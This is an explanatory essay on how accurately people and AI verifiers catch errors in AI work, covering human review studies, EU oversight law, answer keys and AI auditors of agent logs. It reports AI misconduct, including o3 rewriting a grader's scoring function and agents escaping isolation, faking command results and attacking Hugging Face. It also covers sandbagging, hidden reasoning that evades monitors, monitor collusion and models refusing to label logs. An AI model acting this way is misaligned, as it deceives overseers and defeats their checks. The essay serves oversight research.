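On matters of fact, researchers can measure people's error rates. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement in the task description. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

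Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

The agent's billing code had a defect that would worry the payment company: it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Most participants checked something, but often not the right thing.

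| What went wrong | Unfixed defects |
| --- | --- |
| Did nothing beyond the automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

A reviewer who only has to reject bad code would have succeeded in the last four cases, which would raise the detection rate to 45%. Skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose, since participants fixed 8% of one kind and 75% of another.

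After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. Their success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the next three, although practice may explain part of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

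A person could find these defects with a well-chosen test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are also likely to make mistakes unlike those people make, and that reviewers may struggle to recognise them.

### When training rewards approval

Unlike planted defects, a model trained to win approval might adapt to the people looking for its flaws. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Training needs so many ratings that developers usually replace the people with a *reward model* that imitates how they rate.

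Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story. Ten engineering and computer science students each had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on tests they wrote. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF training. After training, evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were correct only slightly more often. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 30% to 48%. For wrong answers to the story questions, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

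In a pilot study for the programming task, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it passed all the benchmark's tests (0.49). Wen and colleagues used those two tests as the training reward, and the trained model wrote wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

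Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original paper's training. On the story questions, the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained saw such a short extract that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, it didn't have enough information to answer the question, so it could learn to be persuasive but hardly to be right.

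Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so being right had become a good way to earn reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

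This criticism greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it doesn't affect the measurements of how well people judged the answers. Whatever produced the persuasive wrong answers, people who had three minutes to judge them accepted about two thirds of them.

### People who have AI help

An AI assistant might make up for these weaknesses. In the talk quoted earlier, Leike described an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries, with or without a model's critiques. The critiques helped them find more flaws in summaries by AI and by people, including summaries that contained a deliberate error. But people who find more flaws can still reach the wrong verdict.

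In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 non-experts two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. But the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so anyone who always accepted it would have scored 75%.

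In a longer study, 106 freelancers each judged 48 of GPT-4's answers, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They scored 74%, or 73% if they also had research suggestions written by GPT-4. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. Research made participants more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

These models are old, and newer ones know more. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues provide a more recent comparison in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tested GPT-5-mini against more than 420 people recruited online. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of the people was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. The best rule the researchers could build,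 based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3%. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

| Experiment | People alone | People with AI help | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recchia and colleagues, discussion with GPT-3.5 | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research on GPT-4's answers | – | 74% | 75% |
| Xu and colleagues, questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |

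The apparent narrow lead in the bottom row for people with help comes from only 122 test questions. The help was the model's two most likely answers with an explanation of each. It mattered mainly when the model was right, raising people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The smaller gain is the relevant one because a last check is useful only if it catches the model's errors.

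Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice too readily *automation bias*. Some forms of help reduce it. In Recchia and colleagues' shorter study, the half of participants who read model-written arguments for both answers before the discussion did better when the model was wrong. Other participants succeeded by noticing that the model contradicted itself. That method will probably become less useful, because a more capable model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

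Human checkers may also fail to act on errors they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) describes three AI agents that jointly rate teaching videos, and an experiment in which experts checked ratings, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They then revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors and 17% of those without, so their final ratings barely reflected whether an error was present.

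Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments. It found that people and AI systems together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. If that pattern holds, giving a person the final say on matters of fact improves results only while the person is the better judge, and scalable oversight is mostly about cases where the person no longer is.

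### The person EU law puts at the end of the chain

Some laws require a human check regardless of how accurate it is. Under the EU's AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

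The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's recitals (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allow both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

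If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches (an invented figure), two people whose errors are independent would both confirm 9%. If the second person simply agrees with the first, the rate stays at 30%, so it matters a great deal that the two-person rule requires them to check "separately". The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

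None of these rules apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the Annex III date was 2 August 2026 until an amendment in July postponed it.

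Laux and Ruschemeier raise several objections to Article 14:

- It makes the supplier responsible for overseers' awareness of automation bias, but the organisation using the system controls their workload and much of their training.
- Suppliers may treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning.
- Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that automation bias caused it.
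- Overseers who are too worried about the bias may reject correct outputs.

They also suggest some replies. Courts could decide that a warning isn't enough, since the law requires *effective* oversight. Experts could examine records for signs of inattention, such as approvals that took two seconds. Lawmakers may also have preferred some human error to letting AI systems take over decisions, though some of the harm would fall on people whose correct results get overturned.

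*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that someone is assigned to press it, but not that the person will press it when they should. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers had an equally clear way to refuse but let 86% of the commands through.

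Supporters of human oversight also give reasons other than accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists human dignity, legitimacy and accountability among them, while acknowledging that people often oversee algorithms badly. A rejected job applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, even if a model would have made fewer mistakes. Accountability remains a reason for human oversight whatever the error rates, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the human check makes the system safe. The paper also notes that people trust an AI system more when they know a human is involved. That extra trust is misplaced if the human catches few errors.

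### Who says what counts as success

Another argument for keeping people as the last check is that an AI system can't decide for us what counts as success. Xu and colleagues argue similarly that judging whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions requires input from people, especially in unfamiliar situations where AI can't reliably determine what people want.

The argument is right that people have to set the standard, but it doesn't follow that they have to check the results. Having authority over what they want doesn't make them good at telling whether they got it. Mathematicians settled what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone proved it, and nobody had to read the 17 million lines of proof. The payment company can likewise decide once how to treat two quick clicks, then use tests or a proof checker to find patches that break the rule.

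The argument is stronger where people can't state the standard in advance. When the company wrote its rule about double clicks, it may not have anticipated a customer who clicked twice because the page froze. People have to keep judging new cases as they arise, but they needn't judge every one. A verifier model could learn to predict their verdicts, and the company could measure its accuracy by asking people about a sample of cases and treating their verdicts as the standard. The sample would need plenty of unusual cases, because the model is most likely to be wrong about those.

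It also matters whose judgement is used. An engineer who approves a refund page knows that it seems clear to them, but customers may still find it confusing. The engineer's approval is only indirect evidence of what customers find clear, so asking some customers would probably be better.

### When AI helps people decide what they want

Leike hoped that machines would eventually do all the intellectual work of evaluation, leaving people to express their preferences. He added that this is hard in complex situations, because people need to understand what is going on before they know what they prefer.

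Suppose a manager choosing a refund policy at the payment company reads in an AI summary that a new rule would halve fraud and delay 1% of refunds, and approves it. The summary left out that most of the delayed refunds belong to people who need the money that week. The manager has expressed a real preference, but about a different policy from the one on offer. The company can correct this like any other factual error, by having someone check the summary against the data.

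The problem is harder if the summaries change what the manager cares about. After a year of reports that put fraud at the top and barely mention hardship, the manager might read the full data and still approve. The approval would be sincere and well informed, but the system under review would have partly shaped it.

Influence alone can't disqualify a human verdict, since everyone's values come partly from parents, colleagues and newspapers. But if an AI system can change the standard people judge it by, meeting that standard is weaker evidence that the system is doing what people wanted.

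The company could test for this by giving randomly chosen managers summaries of the same cases from different models, and giving others only the raw data. If the verdicts vary with the model that wrote the summary, they partly reflect that model's slant. If they don't vary, a slant unique to one model is probably not affecting them, but all the models might share a slant. Comparing these verdicts with those based on raw data would help reveal a shared slant, as long as managers can still understand the cases without help. Once they can't, the company has no unassisted verdicts for comparison, and the model that writes the summaries belongs in the trusted base even though a person makes the final decision.

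## Measuring a verifier against known answers

Factual verdicts are easier to test than summaries that may influence what their readers want. The payment company can collect patches whose faults it already knows, run the verifier model on them and count the model's mistakes. Such a collection is an *answer key* if people know the right answers independently of the verifier they are testing.

Suppose a company's answer key has 200 patches that engineers broke on purpose and 200 that have run for years without trouble. If the verifier accepts 30 of the broken patches and rejects eight of the sound ones, its false acceptance rate is about 15% and its false rejection rate about 4%. The company doesn't need a second verifier to judge the first one's verdicts. It relies on its engineers' record of what they broke and on a correct count, and few people would demand a further check on either.

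That ends the regress for this model on this kind of patch. The company can infer little from the 15% about another model, or about faults that no engineer thought to plant.

Keys can also be wrong, as many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified were. If 5% of a key's answers are wrong, and a verifier errs on 1% of items independently of the key, the two disagree on about 5.9% of items, and the verifier's error rate looks about six times higher than it is. If the verifier makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, it looks better than it is, which is more dangerous. Rechecking the items where they disagree fixes the first problem but not the second, because shared mistakes never produce disagreements.

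### Where the answers come from

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to test oversight methods, now called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than its overseers but worse than experts. The overseers try to get correct answers out of the model without consulting experts, and the experts then mark the results. Bowman and colleagues tried a version in 2022, using exam questions and questions about stories that participants had too little time to read, with the official answers in place of expert marking. People who simply chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model or people alone. Similar later experiments by Recchia, Xu and their colleagues were less encouraging.

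Sandwiching can test an oversight method only while somebody knows more than the model. Researchers can extend its reach by giving the experts more time or information than the overseers get, but for tasks no expert can do, they have to assume that the method still works.

Planted errors can test a verifier without a better expert, and they can also help estimate how many natural errors remain. Suppose engineers plant 20 bugs in a program, and the verifier finds 15 of them plus 30 bugs that nobody planted. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the verifier found 75% of both kinds, so the program had about 40 natural bugs and about 10 remain. But the results would be the same if the natural bugs were subtler and the verifier found only 30% of them, in which case the program had 100 and 70 remain.

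Besides bugs, researchers can plant a hidden objective in a model and test whether auditors find it. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored it, then asked four teams of researchers to investigate without telling them that this was its objective. Because Anthropic knew the objective, it could check the teams' answers. Three of the four teams found it. This shows that such an audit can succeed, but four attempts on one model are weak evidence of how often audits would succeed in general. A model that picks up a bad objective by accident might also hide it differently from one that researchers trained to have it.

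An answer key needs clean items as well as faulty ones, because a verifier that reports a problem every time would get a perfect score on a key made up entirely of faulty items. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier model to question other models and discover behaviours planted in their instructions. They first tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings looked, and then for succeeding on targets with a planted behaviour. In these attempts, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewarding the better of two investigations of the same target worked better, but they still had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false positives low.

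If the company records every verdict, customers' complaints will eventually reveal some of the faulty patches that the verifier model accepted. But rejected patches never go live, so nobody learns which of them were sound. Suppose the model accepted 740 patches, ten of which turned out to be faulty, and rejected 50. If 40 of the rejected patches were faulty, the model caught 80% of all the faulty patches, but if only ten were, it caught 50%. To estimate this share, the company still has to examine some of the rejected patches.

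The company could also run a new model on old patches whose faults were discovered later. But if the model's training data included the bug reports, it may repeat those reports instead of finding the faults itself.

### Correcting a count for the verifier's errors

A company that knows a verifier's error rates can correct its counts. Suppose a verifier flags 12% of items as faulty. On the answer key, it caught 90% of the faulty items and passed 95% of the clean ones, so it wrongly flagged the other 5%. If θ is the true share of faulty items, then

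0.12 = 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ) = 0.05 + 0.85θ,

which gives θ = (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 items, about 82 are faulty, and the verifier flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 clean items. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after two researchers who worked it out for disease screening. It estimates how many items are faulty but can't tell anyone which 46 flags are false or where the eight missed faults are.

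The accuracy of the result depends on the key. If the 5% came from five false flags among 100 clean items, the verifier's true false-flag rate could plausibly be about 2% to 11%. Even if the 90% is exact, the true share of faulty items could then be anywhere from about 11% down to 1%. Running the verifier on a million more unlabelled items wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from having only 100 clean items in the key.

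In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true share and the verifier's two rates together, using a small set of human-labelled items and a much larger set labelled only by the verifier. They restrict the verifier's rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This makes the estimates less noisy, but can bias them if a range excludes the true value. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. When they also split the items by how confident the verifier was and estimated each group separately, the reduction reached about 30%.

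Splitting the items can help because verifiers are rarely equally good at everything. Suppose a model catches 95% of obvious faults and 40% of subtle ones. On a key where nine in ten faults are obvious, it catches 89.5%. The same model would catch only 67.5% of the faults that get past the payment company's tests if half of them are subtle.

### What a clean record supports

If a verifier's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the usual 95% upper bound. So 3,000 trials without a mistake are enough to reasonably rule out failure rates above one in a thousand, but not a rate of one in two thousand.

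Only faulty items count toward a verifier's false acceptance rate, so three thousand correct approvals of sound patches don't help estimate it. Anthropic's test set for its coding agent's verifier held 52 real dangerous actions. Even if the verifier had caught all 52, the result would have ruled out only false acceptance rates above 5.6%, at 95% confidence.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the items the verifier will check in use. If a team makes 3,000 test cases by changing the names and amounts in 30 templates, it may have little more than 30 independent trials.

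Very low failure rates take too long to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that should fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule above, supporting that claim would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish reliability at this level. Using several separately written versions doesn't solve this, because the calculation then assumes that they fail independently, and testing can't establish that either.

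Verifier models are easier to copy than aircraft computers, so running time is less of an obstacle to testing them. The main constraint is the supply of known answers. To support a false acceptance rate below one in a million, the payment company would need three million patches that it knows to be faulty, with the kinds of faults found in real patches.

### AI auditors on agent logs

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well verifier models spot misbehaviour in agents' logs. They used METR's MALT dataset, which contains logs from AI agents working on software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of these logs. Hall and Thompson reran METR's earlier tests with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also used a second dataset, of risky actions that agents took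 for ordinary users.

At a 5% false-positive rate (one clean log in 20 flagged), the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. Every auditor flagged a log in which OpenAI's o3, given a programming problem to solve, found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. The model described this openly in its reasoning.

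The two catch rates were measured against different kinds of answer key. For reward hacking, the key is the set of cases that human reviewers noticed, so "nearly all" means nearly all of those cases. Cheating subtle enough to fool both the reviewers and the auditors isn't counted as a miss. For sandbagging, researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. They therefore knew the right answer, but models that sandbag for their own reasons may do it differently.

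Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all. Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt so the results would be comparable, and suspect that a different prompt would have worked. A company planning to rely on one of those models would want to discover the refusals before an incident.

A 5% false-positive rate sounds low, but most logs are clean. The news site OpenTools summarised the results in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would arise if about one log in 30 contained misbehaviour. If misbehaviour is rarer, the ratio gets much worse. For 100,000 logs and an auditor that catches 80% of real cases:

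| Logs with misbehaviour | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors can't feasibly catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second claim is too optimistic when misbehaviour is rare. In the bottom row, the auditor flags 5.075% of the logs. If its real false-positive rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, correcting for false positives would give a negative number of bad logs. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take roughly 180,000 logs known to be clean.

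### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a faulty answer key. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into programs through a specified weakness. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

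Cotra, another METR researcher and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

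The investigators gave three reasons to doubt the analysis:

- The analysis agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.
- They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it gave malicious code a harmless description.
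- They might have lied. The investigators noticed no case of this but weren't confident that they would have.

Spot checks were hard because the analysis agents produced over a thousand pages, and short extracts made little sense out of context. The investigators got firmer evidence by finding questions they could answer another way.

One such question was whether the transcripts covered all the agents involved. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. In an early set of about 285 transcripts, the agent could identify the writers of only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied many more transcripts. In the final set, the agent found the exact action for 93 of the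 100 messages and a likely author for six more. If those 99 matches are right, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is just under 5%, which is consistent with METR's estimate that the set accounts for well over 95% of the activity. Although an AI agent also did this search, a person can confirm a match by comparing the message with the command that wrote it, which is far easier than judging a summary of a million-token transcript.

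The investigators also had to work out when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. They estimated the rest from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid a known time, estimated it from the known times around it and compared the two. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

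The 139,000 known times make a large test set, but mostly an easy one. Known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had others close to it. In stretches with few clock readings, errors could reach hours. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, ten of which fell between clock readings. Their estimates for those ten were within a few minutes of the true times. This test was closer to the real task than the larger one, but ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

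A third episode shows that a clean search is weak evidence that a problem is absent. During their second visit, the investigators had analysis agents search the transcripts for deception and evasion of detection. The search missed that agents had been faking the results of their own commands. After follow-up work turned up some examples, a search aimed specifically at tampering led to at least 96 cases, in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to recognise.

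The faked results also raise doubts about the transcripts, a layer below the analysis agents. The attacking agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and many wanted to alter them. The investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded in changing past entries, but couldn't rule it out. If the transcripts were wrong, even a perfect analysis agent would have reported the wrong events.

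Planting invented incidents in copies of the transcripts would directly measure the analysis agents' catch rate. This would test whether the agents can find misconduct, but a dishonest agent could still report the planted incidents and omit real ones, particularly if the planted ones looked artificial.

### When a measurement expires

A verifier's measured error rate can go out of date when the items it checks change, even if the verifier itself doesn't. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that one monitor's miss rate rose from under 1% to 23% when researchers tested it on different attacks.

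Training the overseen system against the verifier also changes the items, shifting them toward errors the verifier misses. If a patch-writing model earns a reward whenever the verifier model approves, and the verifier overlooks time-zone errors, training may fill the patches with them. The verifier would still score 85% on last year's broken patches, so the company needs to test it on new faulty patches from the trained model. The company should also keep some of its answer key out of training altogether.

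Results also lose their value if the overseen system can tell a test from real use. Suppose researchers ask a model to attempt sabotage to measure how often a monitor catches it. If the model holds back its best ideas, the monitor's catch rate will look too high. Verifiers might recognise tests too, and check an obviously artificial case more carefully than the thousandth routine one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been tracking whether newer models are harder to monitor. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors often read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down while working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties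 that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down, and a monitor that reads written reasoning can't see a plan worked out that way.

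Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out this way in ordinary use. In simulated tests with a monitor that saw only actions, recent models escaped from a restricted environment unnoticed more often than earlier ones. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

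The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Better base models and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

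An error rate therefore describes how a verifier performs on the particular system it oversees. If the payment company upgrades its coding agent, the verifier model's old score describes only how it handled the old agent. The company should measure again after changing either model. Between upgrades, it can test the verifier by mixing known-faulty patches into the ordinary queue, with a safeguard that stops them from going live if the verifier accepts them. Mixing them in would also make it harder for the verifier to recognise the test.

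### Claims for outsiders to test

Developers have an obvious interest in good scores for their own verifiers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to test the claims on which a developer's case for safety depends, among them that its monitors are trusted. An earlier paper from Apollo and several other organisations, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), sets out three claims that a developer could make about a model that might secretly work against it:

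1. The model isn't capable of scheming.
2. It isn't capable of causing serious harm by scheming.
3. Safeguards would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if it tried to get around them.

Known answers can help with each claim. For the claims about capability, evaluators need to know that a model that fails a test can't do the task and isn't sandbagging. They can try their methods on models whose hidden abilities they already know. For the claim about safeguards, they can have a model deliberately attack the safeguards and count how many attacks succeed. Balesni and colleagues also discuss evidence that a model shares its developer's aims, and acknowledge that many of the assumptions behind these arguments are not yet secure.

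Whether a monitor is trusted is separate from how many attacks it catches. Researchers who design safeguards against scheming models usually call a monitor trusted if they are confident that it isn't scheming itself, often because it is too weak to do so. This is a claim about one kind of trustworthiness, and it needs evidence. A monitor could catch 99% of attacks by other models and still let through attacks by copies of itself. Evaluators could compare its catch rates on these two kinds of attack, and add messages that ask it to let an attack through. If it ignored such a message in all of 300 trials, they could rule out a collusion rate above 1% for messages of that kind, but not for signals they hadn't thought of.

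Outsiders can keep their answer key from the developer, so the developer can't tune a monitor to it. But they usually depend on the developer for the evidence. METR's investigators first worked with transcripts that covered less than a third of the activity, and they discovered this only because they could check the transcripts against a separate record of the messages.

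## What agreement between verifiers shows

Answer keys take work to build, and they go out of date when the payment company upgrades its coding agent. Until it has a new key, the company can run several verifiers on the same patches and compare their verdicts.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two verifiers judge the same ten patches. One accepts nine and the other accepts three, so they differ on at least six. Exactly one of them is wrong each time they differ, so together they made at least six mistakes. At least one verifier therefore made three or more mistakes, which means it was at most 70% accurate on these patches. We can work this out from the acceptance counts without inspecting any of the patches.

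*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a requirement, such as that every verifier must be right about more than half of the items of each kind. A program then searches the possible answer keys for one under which all the verifiers would meet the requirement. If it finds none, the alarm goes off.

The worked example uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbot answers and choose A, B or a tie. GPT-4 chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times. The benchmark's authors, voting as a panel, chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times. The 25 correct labels could be divided among A, B and tie in 351 ways, and each division limits how many items each judge could have labeled correctly. If eight of the correct labels were ties, for instance, GPT-4 could have been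 right about at most three of them, because it chose a tie only three times.

A longer paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), reports that the alarm goes off here for any requirement above 46%. That figure seems to be a mistake. Suppose the key has six As, 15 Bs and four ties. The judges' totals then allow these results:

| Judge | Right on the 6 As | Right on the 15 Bs | Right on the 4 ties |
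| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| The benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Both judges would be right about at least two thirds of every kind, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off. The totals do rule out both judges being right about more than two thirds of every kind, because the answer key could then contain at most five As, 14 Bs and four ties, for a total of only 23 items.

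If the program is correct and every item has one right answer, the alarm is never false. The program always tries the true key, so if the judges met the requirement, it would find at least one key under which they do. But the program must also be trusted, and the 46% figure shows that it can be wrong.

Disagreement also doesn't show which verifier is wrong. In the ten-patch example, the first verifier made no mistakes if exactly the nine patches it accepted are sound, and the second made none if exactly the three it accepted are. The test itself may also be at fault. Human experts agreed on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, so some comparisons may have no right answer.

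Comparing only the verifiers' totals can miss many mistakes. If two verifiers each accept five of ten patches, their totals match even if they accepted opposite halves and so made ten mistakes between them. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore suggests also comparing their verdicts item by item.

No version of the method can prove correctness from agreement. If two verifiers return the same ten verdicts, both may be right every time or wrong every time. Some designs overlook this. For example, *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes a system that uses several AI judges to score AI outputs for legal compliance. It sensibly asks a human to decide when the scores differ widely, but it treats close scores as reliable without human review. In Dussert's tests, the four small models used as judges matched the annotated answers only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, so they could have shared many mistakes.

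### Estimating accuracy from three verifiers

Agreement is much more informative if we can assume that verifiers make their mistakes independently. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates without knowing the right diagnoses. It assumes that once you know the right answer, one verifier's verdict doesn't help you predict another's.

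A simplified version shows why three verifiers are enough. Suppose each verifier is equally accurate on sound and faulty patches. Define a verifier's *edge* as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a coin-flipper has an edge of 0 and a perfect verifier has an edge of 1. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and they agree on a share *A* of items, then

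2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *e*₁*e*₂,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their edges. Three verifiers give three such equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives

*e*₁² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1)/(2*A*₂₃ − 1).

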